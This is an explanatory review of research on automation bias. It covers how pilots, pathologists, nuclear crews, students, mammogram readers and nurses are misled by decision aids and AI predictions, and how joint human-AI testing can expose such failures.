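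The groups were also very small. Smith and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", but the counts were four pilots and one. If both versions were equally likely to lead to the poor route, groups of ten would differ by at least this much about three times in ten. The thinking-aloud records and the contrast in the first case are better evidence that the suggestion changed how the pilots reasoned. In the fourth case, the suggestion made little difference to the outcome. Seven of the ten automatic users took the suggested northern detour, compared with five in each of the other groups, and both directions were acceptable.

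The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route was given no suggestion. He built his route one leg at a time, picking whichever next point was further from the nearest storm, which took him east without his ever comparing the eastern and western routes. He also used the forecast map to plan the start of the flight, so he avoided storms south of Pueblo that had not yet formed. Afterwards he too said the western route was clearly better.

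### When the machine agrees with the operator's own mistake

The pilots with the automatic version saw an answer before they had formed their own. In other settings, the expert forms a view first and the machine then gives the same answer. Researchers call this false confirmation when both are wrong.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for confirmation bias among 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of cells in tissue images that were tumour cells. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with estimates from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about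 half of them. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues focused on images where the final answer was off by more than five percentage points and where the expert's original estimate, the AI's estimate and the final answer were all too high or all too low. For each extra point between the expert's original estimate and the AI's, the final answer was about 0.61 points further from the AI's. The experts may have given more weight to advice that was close to their own view, but the same result would appear if they always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate, however far away it was. The researchers ran a second analysis to separate the two possibilities.

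Rosbach and colleagues divided the cases by whether the AI's figure was within 15 points of the expert's original estimate, and calculated how much weight each had in the expert's final answer. When the two were close, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's own estimate 0.25, compared with 0.43 and 0.47 when they were further apart. The experts were also more confident when the AI's figure had been close to theirs, at 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24. The researchers conclude that the AI's agreement triggered confirmation bias.

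The evidence for that is suggestive at best. Two figures that are always within 15 points of each other rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate their influence. The researchers also required all the errors to run in the same direction in the close cases but not in the distant ones, and this filter could itself alter the weights. A more direct measure of how far the experts moved towards the AI gave a much smaller gap, 0.55 against 0.49. Some images may have looked easier, which would make experts agree more with the AI and feel more confident without any bias. Nobody judged the images a second time without the AI, so we can't tell how much the experts would have changed their answers anyway.

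The countdown had an effect the researchers did not expect. The experts' overall shift towards the AI's figure rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on the same measure, but how far they ended up from that figure depended less on whether it matched their first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts accept advice less selectively. If so, a short deadline makes experts less likely to favour advice that matches their own view, but also less careful in checking any advice.

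If the AI reached its figure independently, a match is some evidence that the expert was right. But both may have made the same mistake for the same reason, for instance because heavy staining made healthy cells look like tumour cells. Their agreement then adds little evidence, as in the tank example, where the second screen repeated the first one's calculation.

False confirmation, in which an AI agrees with an expert's wrong judgement, deprives the expert of a chance to be corrected, and perhaps of the doubt that would have prompted a second look. This harm differs from that of wrong advice that overturns a correct judgement, because the expert was already wrong and the final answer may be no worse. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenbacke on doctors judging the risk of recurrent ear infections. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong decision after the AI had agreed with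 it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Establishing whether the AI caused any of these errors would require knowing how often doctors correct themselves without advice.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues asked 81 members of the public to choose one of three diagnoses for short descriptions of symptoms, then played them a spoken recommendation presented as coming from an AI. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the recommendation contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and barely moved after contradiction. A perfectly rational person would also change more often after disagreement and become more confident after agreement, so this pattern alone doesn't show the confirmation bias that the researchers describe. They did not score any diagnosis as correct, so they could not tell whether people changed too often or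 too rarely.

These participants had already committed to an answer, yet they changed it nearly half the time when contradicted. This suggests that people don't always hold on to their first hypothesis, at least when they have no medical training and little at stake.

### Fixation where no computer suggests a diagnosis

People can settle on a wrong explanation even when no computer suggests one. In a 1990 chapter, Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three patterns of fixation in people who run dynamic, risky systems. Some people stick to one explanation or plan that isn't working. Some jump from one explanation to another without considering the right one. Others treat every sign of trouble as compatible with everything being normal. A decision aid could encourage the first pattern by naming a cause, the second by listing several wrong causes, and the third by staying silent.

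Nuclear operators showed the same behaviour in a simulator at Halden in Norway. In *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018) reanalysed 2014 recordings of five licensed crews. No system offered the crews a diagnosis. In the first scenario, a small leak developed in one steam generator, a vessel where heat from the reactor boils water. Eight minutes later, a tube began to fail in another steam generator, and this second leak grew until it hid the effects of the first. The crews needed to isolate both steam generators to avoid releasing radioactive steam.

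Radiation from a large leak can register on the detectors of undamaged equipment nearby, an effect operators call "shine". This gave the crews a plausible reason to dismiss the smaller leak. Some crews first attributed the second steam generator's readings to shine from the first, then, as the second leak grew, attributed the first generator's readings to shine from the second. They had changed their minds about which generator was damaged but still assumed that only one was. That assumption had been true for the first minutes of the incident, so the crews had to notice that it no longer was.

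Their search for evidence often stopped halfway. Two crews suspected the smaller leak and sent a field operator to take samples, but never asked for the results. A third realised that both steam generators were leaking only when the field operator called to report radiation in each. In a fourth, two members repeatedly proposed testing for a second leak, but the supervisor disagreed and the crew dropped the idea. The most successful crew considered from the start that there might be one leak or two, and its members spoke of the "ruptured steam generator or generators" while other crews were already referring to a single one. An expert assessor rated this crew 4.7 out of 5 and the others between 2.7 and 3.8.

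Keeping several explanations open did not guarantee success. In the second scenario, which involved leaks that the crews could not isolate, the same crew again searched actively but scored only 2.5. It located one leak well but then handled the reactor's cooling badly, possibly because it was repeating one procedure while starting another. Another crew also put a lot of effort into finding the leaks and scored highest, at 4.0. Five crews are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers also describe their work as exploratory, and the crews came from plants that differed from the simulated one.

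The crews did have written emergency procedures, which told them how to treat symptoms but did not require them to find the cause. In the first scenario, all the crews tried early on to get samples, and all but one gave up after entering the procedures. Andersen and colleagues think the procedures discouraged the crews from exploring alternatives, although they had no crews working without procedures for comparison. If they are right, some of the narrowing comes from having any authoritative instruction to follow, printed or computerised.

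### What automation adds

People fixate even without a decision aid, so an aid can be blamed only for errors that would not have happened without it. Skitka's comparison of students with and without a message panel isolates such errors in noticing problems. The evidence that aids cause errors in explaining problems is weaker. The Halden study had no aided crews, the pathology study had no unaided second round, and the difference in the flight-planning experiment rests on three pilots in ten.

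Those studies still point to ways a computer's suggestion differs from an operator's own hunch. The suggestion is already complete, so its user can skip the work that would have exposed a weakness, as the pilots did when they checked a completed route on a national map. It is also the same for everyone. In the third flight-planning case, the sketching pilots chose widely different routes, while most pilots in the other groups chose one of the two routes the computer could produce. A colleague with a different hunch can challenge an operator's own mistake, but when the mistake comes from a tool, everyone who uses that tool may start from it, including staff at other sites.

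Automation can also help operators abandon a wrong explanation. The Halden crew that received an unexpected call from the field operator promptly dropped its single-leak theory, and participants in Röthlingshöfer's experiment changed their answers in nearly half of the trials in which the recommendation contradicted them. A decision aid could have the same effect as that call if it uses evidence the crew has not already explained away. Whether a suggestion narrows or widens the search depends partly on whether it arrives before or after the operator has formed a theory and, if after, whether it contradicts that theory.

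### How the flight-planning researchers would change the tool

One response to all this is to take suggestions away and make people do the work themselves. Smith and colleagues reject it as too simple. Sketching did not stop one pilot from finding the dangerous route on his own, and another flew all the way round the eastern side of the storms, using 24% more fuel than the western detour would have needed. They also expected future tools to offer far more data, which would make an unaided search harder. Their proposals try to keep the computer's power to search while giving the pilot a reason to examine what it finds:

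- The computer could show the best route in each direction, such as one north of a storm and one south, so that the pilot has to look at the weather in order to choose.
- It could warn the pilot when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or refuse to suggest such a route.
- The display could make it unmistakable whether the pilot is looking at current or forecast weather.
- A ground dispatcher could review the crew's route on the same maps, or the crew could review the dispatcher's.
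- Pilots could keep the sketching function, because they differ in how much fuel they would spend to stay further from a storm.

Smith and colleagues did not test these changes, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the options the computer displays and miss a better one. Later researchers have tried the first change with lists of diagnoses from language models. Even a second option may not be enough. In the third case, the pilot who rejected the western detour because of its turbulence already had both directions to choose from. Having both would have helped him only if he had judged them by the same standards.

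## Why operators fail to check, or check and still miss the error

An operator who receives a wrong diagnosis can still check it, and in most of the experiments described so far, finding the evidence against it took only a glance or a click. In the tank example, where the alarm display gives a failed pump as the cause, the operator might never look at the flow gauge, might look without registering that the flow is normal, or might register the normal flow but decide that the alarm is more likely to be right. An investigator could describe all three as a failure to check, although they have different causes.

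Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which the operator never looks at the reading, from a strong form, in which the operator knowingly sides with the alarm. Neither form covers the operator who looks at the reading without taking it in, although laboratory records suggest that this happens often.

### Attention as a shared cause

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias largely share a cause, although researchers had mostly treated the first as a fault in monitoring and the second as a fault in decision-making. When a machine handles a task, people withdraw attention from the raw data behind it. They may stop looking at the data, or keep looking but process less of what they see. How much attention they withdraw depends on the person, the situation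 and the system. The account does not explain operators who understand the contrary evidence but still prefer the aid, because their error is one of judgement rather than attention.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, presents a model of where operators look that helps explain the withdrawal. For any part of a workspace,

P(look) = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

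Salience is how much an area stands out, effort is the work of moving one's gaze there, expectancy is how likely something is to happen there, and value is the importance of the task the area serves. When an aid is repeatedly right, operators have less expectancy of finding anything new in the raw data. If the data are also behind a menu, the effort of reaching them makes operators even less likely to look. The model predicts where people look, but not what they take in.

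*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes how a decline in checking could reinforce itself. When an operator accepts a diagnosis and it proves right, the operator trusts the aid more and checks a little less next time. Because the aid is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, which encourages the operator to skip more. If the aid fails, trust falls and the operator checks more. If this is correct, the more reliable the aid, the longer checking can decline before it is needed.

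### What a record of mouse clicks revealed

To distinguish people who don't look at information from those who look but don't take it in, experimenters need to know what each person looked at. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded this using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, a red light came on, and the participant had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, then appeared for ten seconds.

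The researchers determined in advance which readings were needed to confirm or rule out each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, harder ones required three or four, and the hardest required two readings and two test actions on the system. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a communication signal, so they had to check diagnoses while doing other work.

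The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. The first group had no aid. The second group's aid displayed a diagnosis, the third's also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth's carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the next one wrongly.

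Eighteen of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so skipped checks explain less than half of the aided students' errors.

The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual, so it's unlikely that they saw the conflict and thought it over before siding with the aid. The extra time can't explain why the first group noticed the conflict, since anyone who notices a conflict will pause over it.

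### Looking at a reading without taking it in

Manzey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 88 other students, all using the most automated aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. (Reichenbach and colleagues had published a shorter report of the same experiment two years earlier.)

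Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

Manzey and colleagues compare the four students to people who show inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. But three of the four came away with a reading that matched the aid's diagnosis, which suggests a slightly different error. They reported that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the diagnosis had been right, when it was in fact much lower. This resembles the case of the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire.

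The students answered after making their decision, so a student might have read the flow correctly, discounted it and then misremembered it. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling the necessary readings. This supports the researchers' view, although those 77 had more reason to remember a reading that had settled their decision.

Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed wrong advice had opened all the evidence against it, so a record showing that an operator opened the right screen is poor evidence that the operator verified anything. Skipped checks were more common in earlier studies with the same simulation, where between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis and most of those who did had not checked it fully.

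### Does each success reduce checking?

The same experiments only partly support the feedback loop. In the second one, students' trust in the aid did respond to experience in the way the loop requires. It rose over the first three half-hour blocks if the aid had not yet failed. A single early failure cut trust sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore it.

Checking followed trust less closely. In the first experiment, students opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this figure did not fall from block to block, although they made less use of readings that were helpful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues consider this sensible, because the students kept the checks that mattered and cut back on the others. In the second experiment, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not, and the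 difference lasted even as trust recovered.

The errors did not fit the loop either, since it predicts more of them after a longer run of correct diagnoses. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that 15 more correct diagnoses made students more careless. The loop may still operate over longer periods than the experiments could cover, because laboratory sessions last hours, while a plant operator may work with the same system for years.

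### When the aid takes over more of the work

How much of the work the aid did also affected how people treated its diagnoses. In the first life-support experiment, all three versions of the aid gave the same diagnoses, but students whose aid would carry out the repair itself ordered it after an average of 20.9 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups. For the hardest faults, they looked at the readings but tended to skip the test actions. They were the only students who never had to carry out any steps after ordering a repair, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that the habit of not carrying out steps spread to their checks.

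This did not lead to more errors. The wrong diagnosis misled six students with the simplest aid, seven with the middle version and five with the most automated one. With only 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found one in an experiment with pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. The pilots did worse when the aid's information was inaccurate, and the drop was larger when the aid also recommended a response.

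Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In one experiment, participants steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct for six trials. On the seventh, wrong coordinates directed the arm into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. The autopilot gave the best results while the coordinates were right and the worst when they were wrong. The guidance line alone gave some of the benefit and did little harm when the coordinates were wrong.

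The proposed reason is that people with more automation lose track of what is happening. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which Wickens presents, found that awareness of the situation declined as the degree of automation increased. The effect was weak, however, and Wickens acknowledges that the correlation does not establish that lost awareness caused the failures.

### A wrong answer does more damage than a missing one

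If operators missed errors only because they had stopped paying attention, an aid that suddenly gave no answer should cause as much trouble as one that suddenly gave a wrong answer, since both would catch them unprepared. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two. Participants controlled a simulated environmental process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. The aid then disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another, while a control group never had an aid. Both failures came as a surprise. Earlier comparisons had been unfair because participants expected one kind of failure more than the other.

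Losing the aid and getting a wrong diagnosis from it both made people slower and less accurate and increased their workload, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. People who lost the aid were only modestly less accurate, so they could evidently still make the diagnosis themselves. This suggests that the larger loss of accuracy came from the wrong diagnosis itself, not from skills or knowledge that had faded while people relied on the aid.

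Wickens and colleagues interpret the effect of the missing aid as complacency. Surprise or lack of recent practice could also explain a slow first diagnosis after several assisted ones, and the study's design does not distinguish between these explanations. The result also does not show that missed alarms are harmless. An operator who expects a diagnosis and finds none knows that there is work to do, but when an alarm fails to sound, everything looks normal to the operator.

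### How much effort a check takes

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from 1983 to 2015 and found automation bias in people doing a single task, usually when the task was diagnosis and the aid's answer was hard to verify. Researchers had long believed that the bias arose only when people were doing several tasks at once. Of 890 papers, 40 met the review's criteria, including the requirement that participants could have checked the aid and done the task without it. Only six came from health care. Lyell and Coiera propose that mental load matters, whether from several tasks or from one difficult check. They also warn that studies reported the bias in very different ways and that few tested it statistically against a control condition.

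The life-support experiment gives some direct support. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, 93.1% for moderately complex ones and 91.1% for the most complex. The decline is modest, and most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had completed their checks.

A test in medicine found no such pattern. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each case included one medicine that the patient should not receive. In a third of the cases the software gave no alerts, in a third it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, and in the rest it missed that medicine and flagged a safe one. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against the software's built-in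 drug reference.

| Alerts | Dangerous medicine missed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of clinical information, while complicated ones had eight and 17. Neither the added complexity nor an interruption with a dose calculation significantly changed the number of errors. Complexity may have made little difference because checking a false alert takes about the same effort in a long case as in a short one, since the student has to look up only the flagged medicine. But this doesn't explain the result for dangerous medicines that weren't flagged, because finding those required checking the whole list. Complexity probably matters when it makes the particular check take more effort, but the evidence for this is weaker than the review alone would suggest.

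### Workload, time pressure and expertise

Adding work does not always make people worse at monitoring automation, and people with too little to do may also lose attention. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), participants watched for one automation failure in a 30-minute session. They missed it more often when they also had other tasks. More of them caught it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, whether they had several tasks or a single simple one. Participants with a single complex task did equally well early and late. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, says clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's error when they have multiple tasks, when the system is generally reliable and at the end of a shift.

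Time pressure has had modest effects where researchers have measured it. When Rosbach and colleagues put pathologists under a countdown, the pathologists' estimates moved only slightly further towards the AI's. The benefit of hurrying may matter more than the deadline. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which used an earlier version of the life-support simulation, the most automated aid acted on its diagnosis unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Its users spent more time on cross-checks than users of a less automated aid. Manzey and colleagues point out that accepting the diagnosis quickly saved no time in that experiment, whereas in their own a quick confirmation started the repair sooner.

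Expertise helps people recognise a contradiction but does not guarantee that they will notice it. Schriver and colleagues (2008) found that expert pilots gave more attention to the relevant cues when something had failed, and that this attention was associated with more accurate decisions. Yet Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded pilots looking at the autopilot's mode display and still misjudging which mode it was in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Wickens describes a more recent case in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used a collision-avoidance aid that was perfectly reliable until it recommended a manoeuvre that would create a second conflict. Their performance fell on that first failure.

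These studies show that experts can make these errors. But few of them gave experts and novices the same task with the same aid, so the evidence doesn't show how much less often experts make the errors.

### How silence misleads

An alarm that stays silent, unlike a wrong diagnosis, gives the operator nothing to test and no particular reason to look. Breast screening shows how a missing alert can still affect a decision. An expert reader examines X-ray images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, and a computer-aided detection tool marks areas that might be cancerous. The designers meant the marks to draw attention to areas the reader had overlooked. Under the rules for using the tool, readers were not to reverse a decision to recall a patient after seeing the marks.

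Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues tested the effect of the tool's mistakes in two studies, published in 2004 as *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the tool's output, and 19 others judged the same cases without it. Half the cases contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the tool had failed to mark correctly. The readers with the tool detected fewer cancers overall, and the difference was greatest for cancers without a correct mark. The researchers ran the second study later with different readers, so the comparison was not randomised. The tool also failed unusually often on these cases, so the result cannot be used to estimate its effect on ordinary screening.

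*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways an absent mark might have this effect. A reader may learn that unmarked areas are usually harmless and search them less thoroughly. Or the reader may search just as thoroughly but require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient whose images have no mark. The second change is harder to detect because the reader sees the suspicious patch and makes a deliberate judgement about it.

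That judgement can be reasonable on average and still be wrong for the patient. Suppose a reader thinks that a faint patch has a 10% chance of being cancer, and recalls anyone whose chance is above 5%. If the tool marks 90% of cancers and 30% of harmless patches, the lack of a mark lowers the chance to 1.6%, and the reader can reasonably decide against a recall. But the tool may be much worse at detecting faint cancers. If it marks only 40% of those, the lack of a mark lowers the chance only to 8.7%, and the reader should still recall the patient. A reader who knows only the tool's overall detection rate will therefore put too much trust in the lack of a mark on a faint patch.

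Alberdi and colleagues conclude that a tool can improve average results while moving risk from one group of patients to another, for example to women of a particular age whose cancers it tends to miss. This fits their analysis of an earlier trial, which had found no overall harm from the tool. They found that the tool reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by other readers on other cases.

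Too many marks can also cause the reader to miss a cancer that the tool has found. If a correct mark sits among a cluster of obviously false ones, the reader may dismiss the whole cluster. Examining all those marks also leaves less time for the rest of the image.

### Is "over-reliance" an explanation?

Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "over-reliance" because of these cases. When a reader misses a cancer that the tool did not mark, saying that the reader over-relied on the tool only restates that both missed it. It does not establish whether the reader searched less, demanded stronger signs of cancer or ran out of time. They object to "complacency" on similar grounds, and cite Neville Moray's argument that calling operators complacent blames them for problems that often lie in the design of the tool.

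Excessive trust is probably not the usual cause. The screening readers showed the bias even though they reported distrusting the aid. According to slides published by the National Academies, trust and actual dependence on automation often have only a weak positive correlation, and people use systems they distrust when the workload is high or their employer requires it. The life-support students also kept checking thoroughly after their trust in the aid had recovered from an early failure.

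However, Alberdi and colleagues themselves cite studies in which stated trust strongly predicted how often people used a tool. In the life-support experiment, a failure of the aid lowered trust and led to more thorough checks. Trust is therefore one cause among several, which supports the objection.

Even when the word names an outcome, it does not cover every error that a tool causes. When a reader misses a correctly marked cancer because false marks surround it, the reader has rejected good advice, which counts as under-reliance. Telling readers to trust the tool less would make this error more likely.

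### When it makes sense to check less

It is reasonable for operators to do somewhat less checking when they have an aid, because aids are meant to save work. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often choose to rely on an imperfect aid to save mental effort for other tasks. But the paper also cites a review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that people may do worse with an aid than without one if the aid is less than roughly 70 to 75% reliable.

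A simple rule covers the individual decision. A check is worthwhile if

q × d × L > c,

where q is the probability that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and catches 80% of errors. If the aid is wrong once in 100 times, checking pays only when a wrong repair would cost more than about 42 minutes. If the aid is wrong once in ten times, checking pays once a wrong repair would cost more than about four minutes. By this standard, a student who skipped a reading in the life-support experiment was not necessarily careless. Manzey and colleagues counted the readings that a student needed to be certain of a diagnosis, and certainty is not always worth its price.

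The hard part for an operator is knowing q, because a run of successes is weaker evidence of it than people tend to assume. An aid that is wrong one time in ten will still give 20 correct diagnoses in a row about 12% of the time, so 20 successes cannot show that it is wrong only once in 100. Its errors may also cluster in unusual cases, as with faint cancers, so an error rate learned from ordinary cases would be too low for those. A sensible way to save effort would therefore be to check familiar cases less and keep checking unusual ones.

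The rule also implies that an operator who checks without attention would lose almost nothing by skipping the check, and would save time. For the students who opened every reading and took in the wrong value, c was as high as for an attentive check, but d was close to zero. Their supervisors would have been worse off than with an operator who openly skipped the check, because the click log would have recorded a complete verification.

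## Experiments with AI predictions in hospitals and control rooms

In the flight and life-support experiments, the experimenters scripted the aids' failures, but a hospital's AI model makes errors that nobody planned, sometimes on patients whom the staff would have judged correctly without it. Many such models can't hold a conversation, unlike the LLMs that some physicians now consult. They display a risk score, a classification or the next step of a procedure, and the user has to decide how much to trust it.

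### Nurses and a misleading risk score

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested a risk score of this kind on 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They published the experiment in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and summarised it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants acted as remote monitors, and each reviewed ten past cases from intensive care. They could always see the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The rest of the display depended on the condition:

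- In the first condition, participants had no help from AI.
- In the second, they saw an AI prediction, given as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention.
- In the third, they saw AI annotations, which highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition.
- In the fourth, they saw both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good judgement meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

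These percentages are relative to how well participants told the two kinds of patient apart without AI, so a decline can exceed 100%. If, without AI, their average concern was 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, the gap would be three points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A decline of 100% would close it, and participants would be equally concerned about both kinds of patient. A decline of 120% would reverse it, and they would be slightly more concerned about the stable patients than the deteriorating ones.

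Morey and colleagues found that the algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses without AI handled easily. In these cases, nurses who saw the misleading predictions rated emergencies as non-emergencies and non-emergencies as emergencies. They did so even though the same screen showed contrary evidence, the vital signs that participants without AI had used to reach better judgements.

The researchers' further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. They conclude that the AI changed how people thought about the patients, and that the errors did not come from low effort or a conscious decision to leave the work to the machine. That may be right, but ratings of concern are indirect evidence of what someone paid attention to. Recording which readings each nurse looked at and could recall, as Manzey and colleagues did with their students,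 would be a stronger test.

The two sets of percentages also describe the best and worst predictions among ten cases, so a typical prediction would have influenced people less. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the students were undergraduates, with varying amounts of clinical training. The analysis accounted for differences in experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how much a misleading score would influence qualified staff.

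### Why highlighted data did not help

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference to the results, although the annotations should have exposed some of the bad predictions. For example, a nurse could see that a low risk score contradicted the steadily rising heart rate highlighted next to it. Annotations without a prediction moved judgement in the same directions as the predictions did, but less.

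Ohio State News reports Rayo's explanation that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the display. The bar also gave nurses a finished judgement, whereas they still had to work out what a highlighted heart rate meant. Every condition with a prediction displayed it prominently, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the prediction itself and how much from the bar's design. The annotations also come from AI, so they are not an independent check on the prediction.

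An earlier experiment found a similar result with a different kind of explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge written cases of acute respiratory failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the clinicians also saw heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

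Jabbour and colleagues also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and by 9.1 points when heat maps accompanied them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A heat map that highlights an irrelevant part of the image can reveal the bias, but only if the clinician notices that the region is irrelevant and concludes that the model is wrong rather than that it has detected something subtle.

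Jabbour's and Morey's experiments are both evidence against relying on explanations to catch bad AI predictions. Jabbour's tested diagnosis from X-rays, and Morey's, two years later, tested monitoring with tables of vital signs. Neither study shows that explanations are useless, since Jabbour's heat maps may have added a little to the benefit of good predictions.

### How a good average can hide a severe loss

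In both experiments, bad predictions hurt performance more than good ones helped it. Jabbour's biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by almost four times as many points as the standard model raised it. Whether such an aid is worth using therefore depends on how often it misleads people.

Morey's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that every prediction is either as correct as the best ones in the experiment or as misleading as the worst. If q is the share that mislead, G the gain from a correct prediction and L the loss from a misleading one, then

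average change = (1 − q) × G − q × L.

At the midpoints of the reported ranges (60% for G and 108% for L), the average benefit reaches zero when about 36% of predictions are misleading, so even a mediocre algorithm would show a benefit on average. The break-even point is 31% at the least favourable ends of the ranges and 41% at the most favourable.

But this average, like the one in the flight experiment, gives losses and gains equal weight, even though a single misleading score on a deteriorating patient can be fatal. The last column of the table weights losses in judgement ten times as heavily as improvements. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and a hospital would have to choose its own.

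| Share of predictions that mislead | Average change in judgement | Balance if losses count ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +58% | +49 |
| 5% | +52% | +3 |
| 10% | +43% | −54 |
| 20% | +26% | −168 |
| 40% | −7% | −396 |

With the heavier weighting, the aid is no longer worth using once about 5% of its predictions are misleading. At that rate, a hospital that reviewed 1,000 patients would still record an average improvement of about 52%. The hospital could not tell from that average that the nurses' ratings for 50 of the patients no longer distinguished an emergency from a false alarm.

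Real predictions fall between the two extremes, which would make both the gains and the losses smaller. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of patient, a hospital's error rate could be acceptable overall but too high on a particular ward.

### Testing people and AI together

Morey, Rayo and Woods draw on results like these in Joint Activity Testing, a method they have been developing since 2020. It differs from the usual evaluation of an algorithm in what it measures and how it reports the results.

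The testers first assemble a set of difficult cases from the field, which must include some on which the algorithm does well, some on which it does poorly and some in between. They then compare how practitioners perform on the cases with and without the tool. They report the results separately for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance, so that success in the first group can't hide failure in the last. TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), from the university's data analytics institute, lists the researchers' two proposed minimum requirements for safety-critical uses: evaluating people and AI together, and doing so across the full range of AI performance.

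The third piece of advice in their essay for AI Frontiers is about responding to failures exposed by tests. The researchers would rather see effort go into helping staff recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted than into patching the algorithm for each case. Patching is a developer's natural response, but they warn that a patch can introduce new weaknesses and that no test finds every old one. One of their preliminary design principles is that a machine should convey how its representation of the world might be wrong, even when it cannot detect the error.

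The method is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data, and choosing the cases takes expertise. Most of the laboratory's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. The researchers are writing software and a guide to simplified analysis so that developers can run such tests earlier, before changes become too costly.

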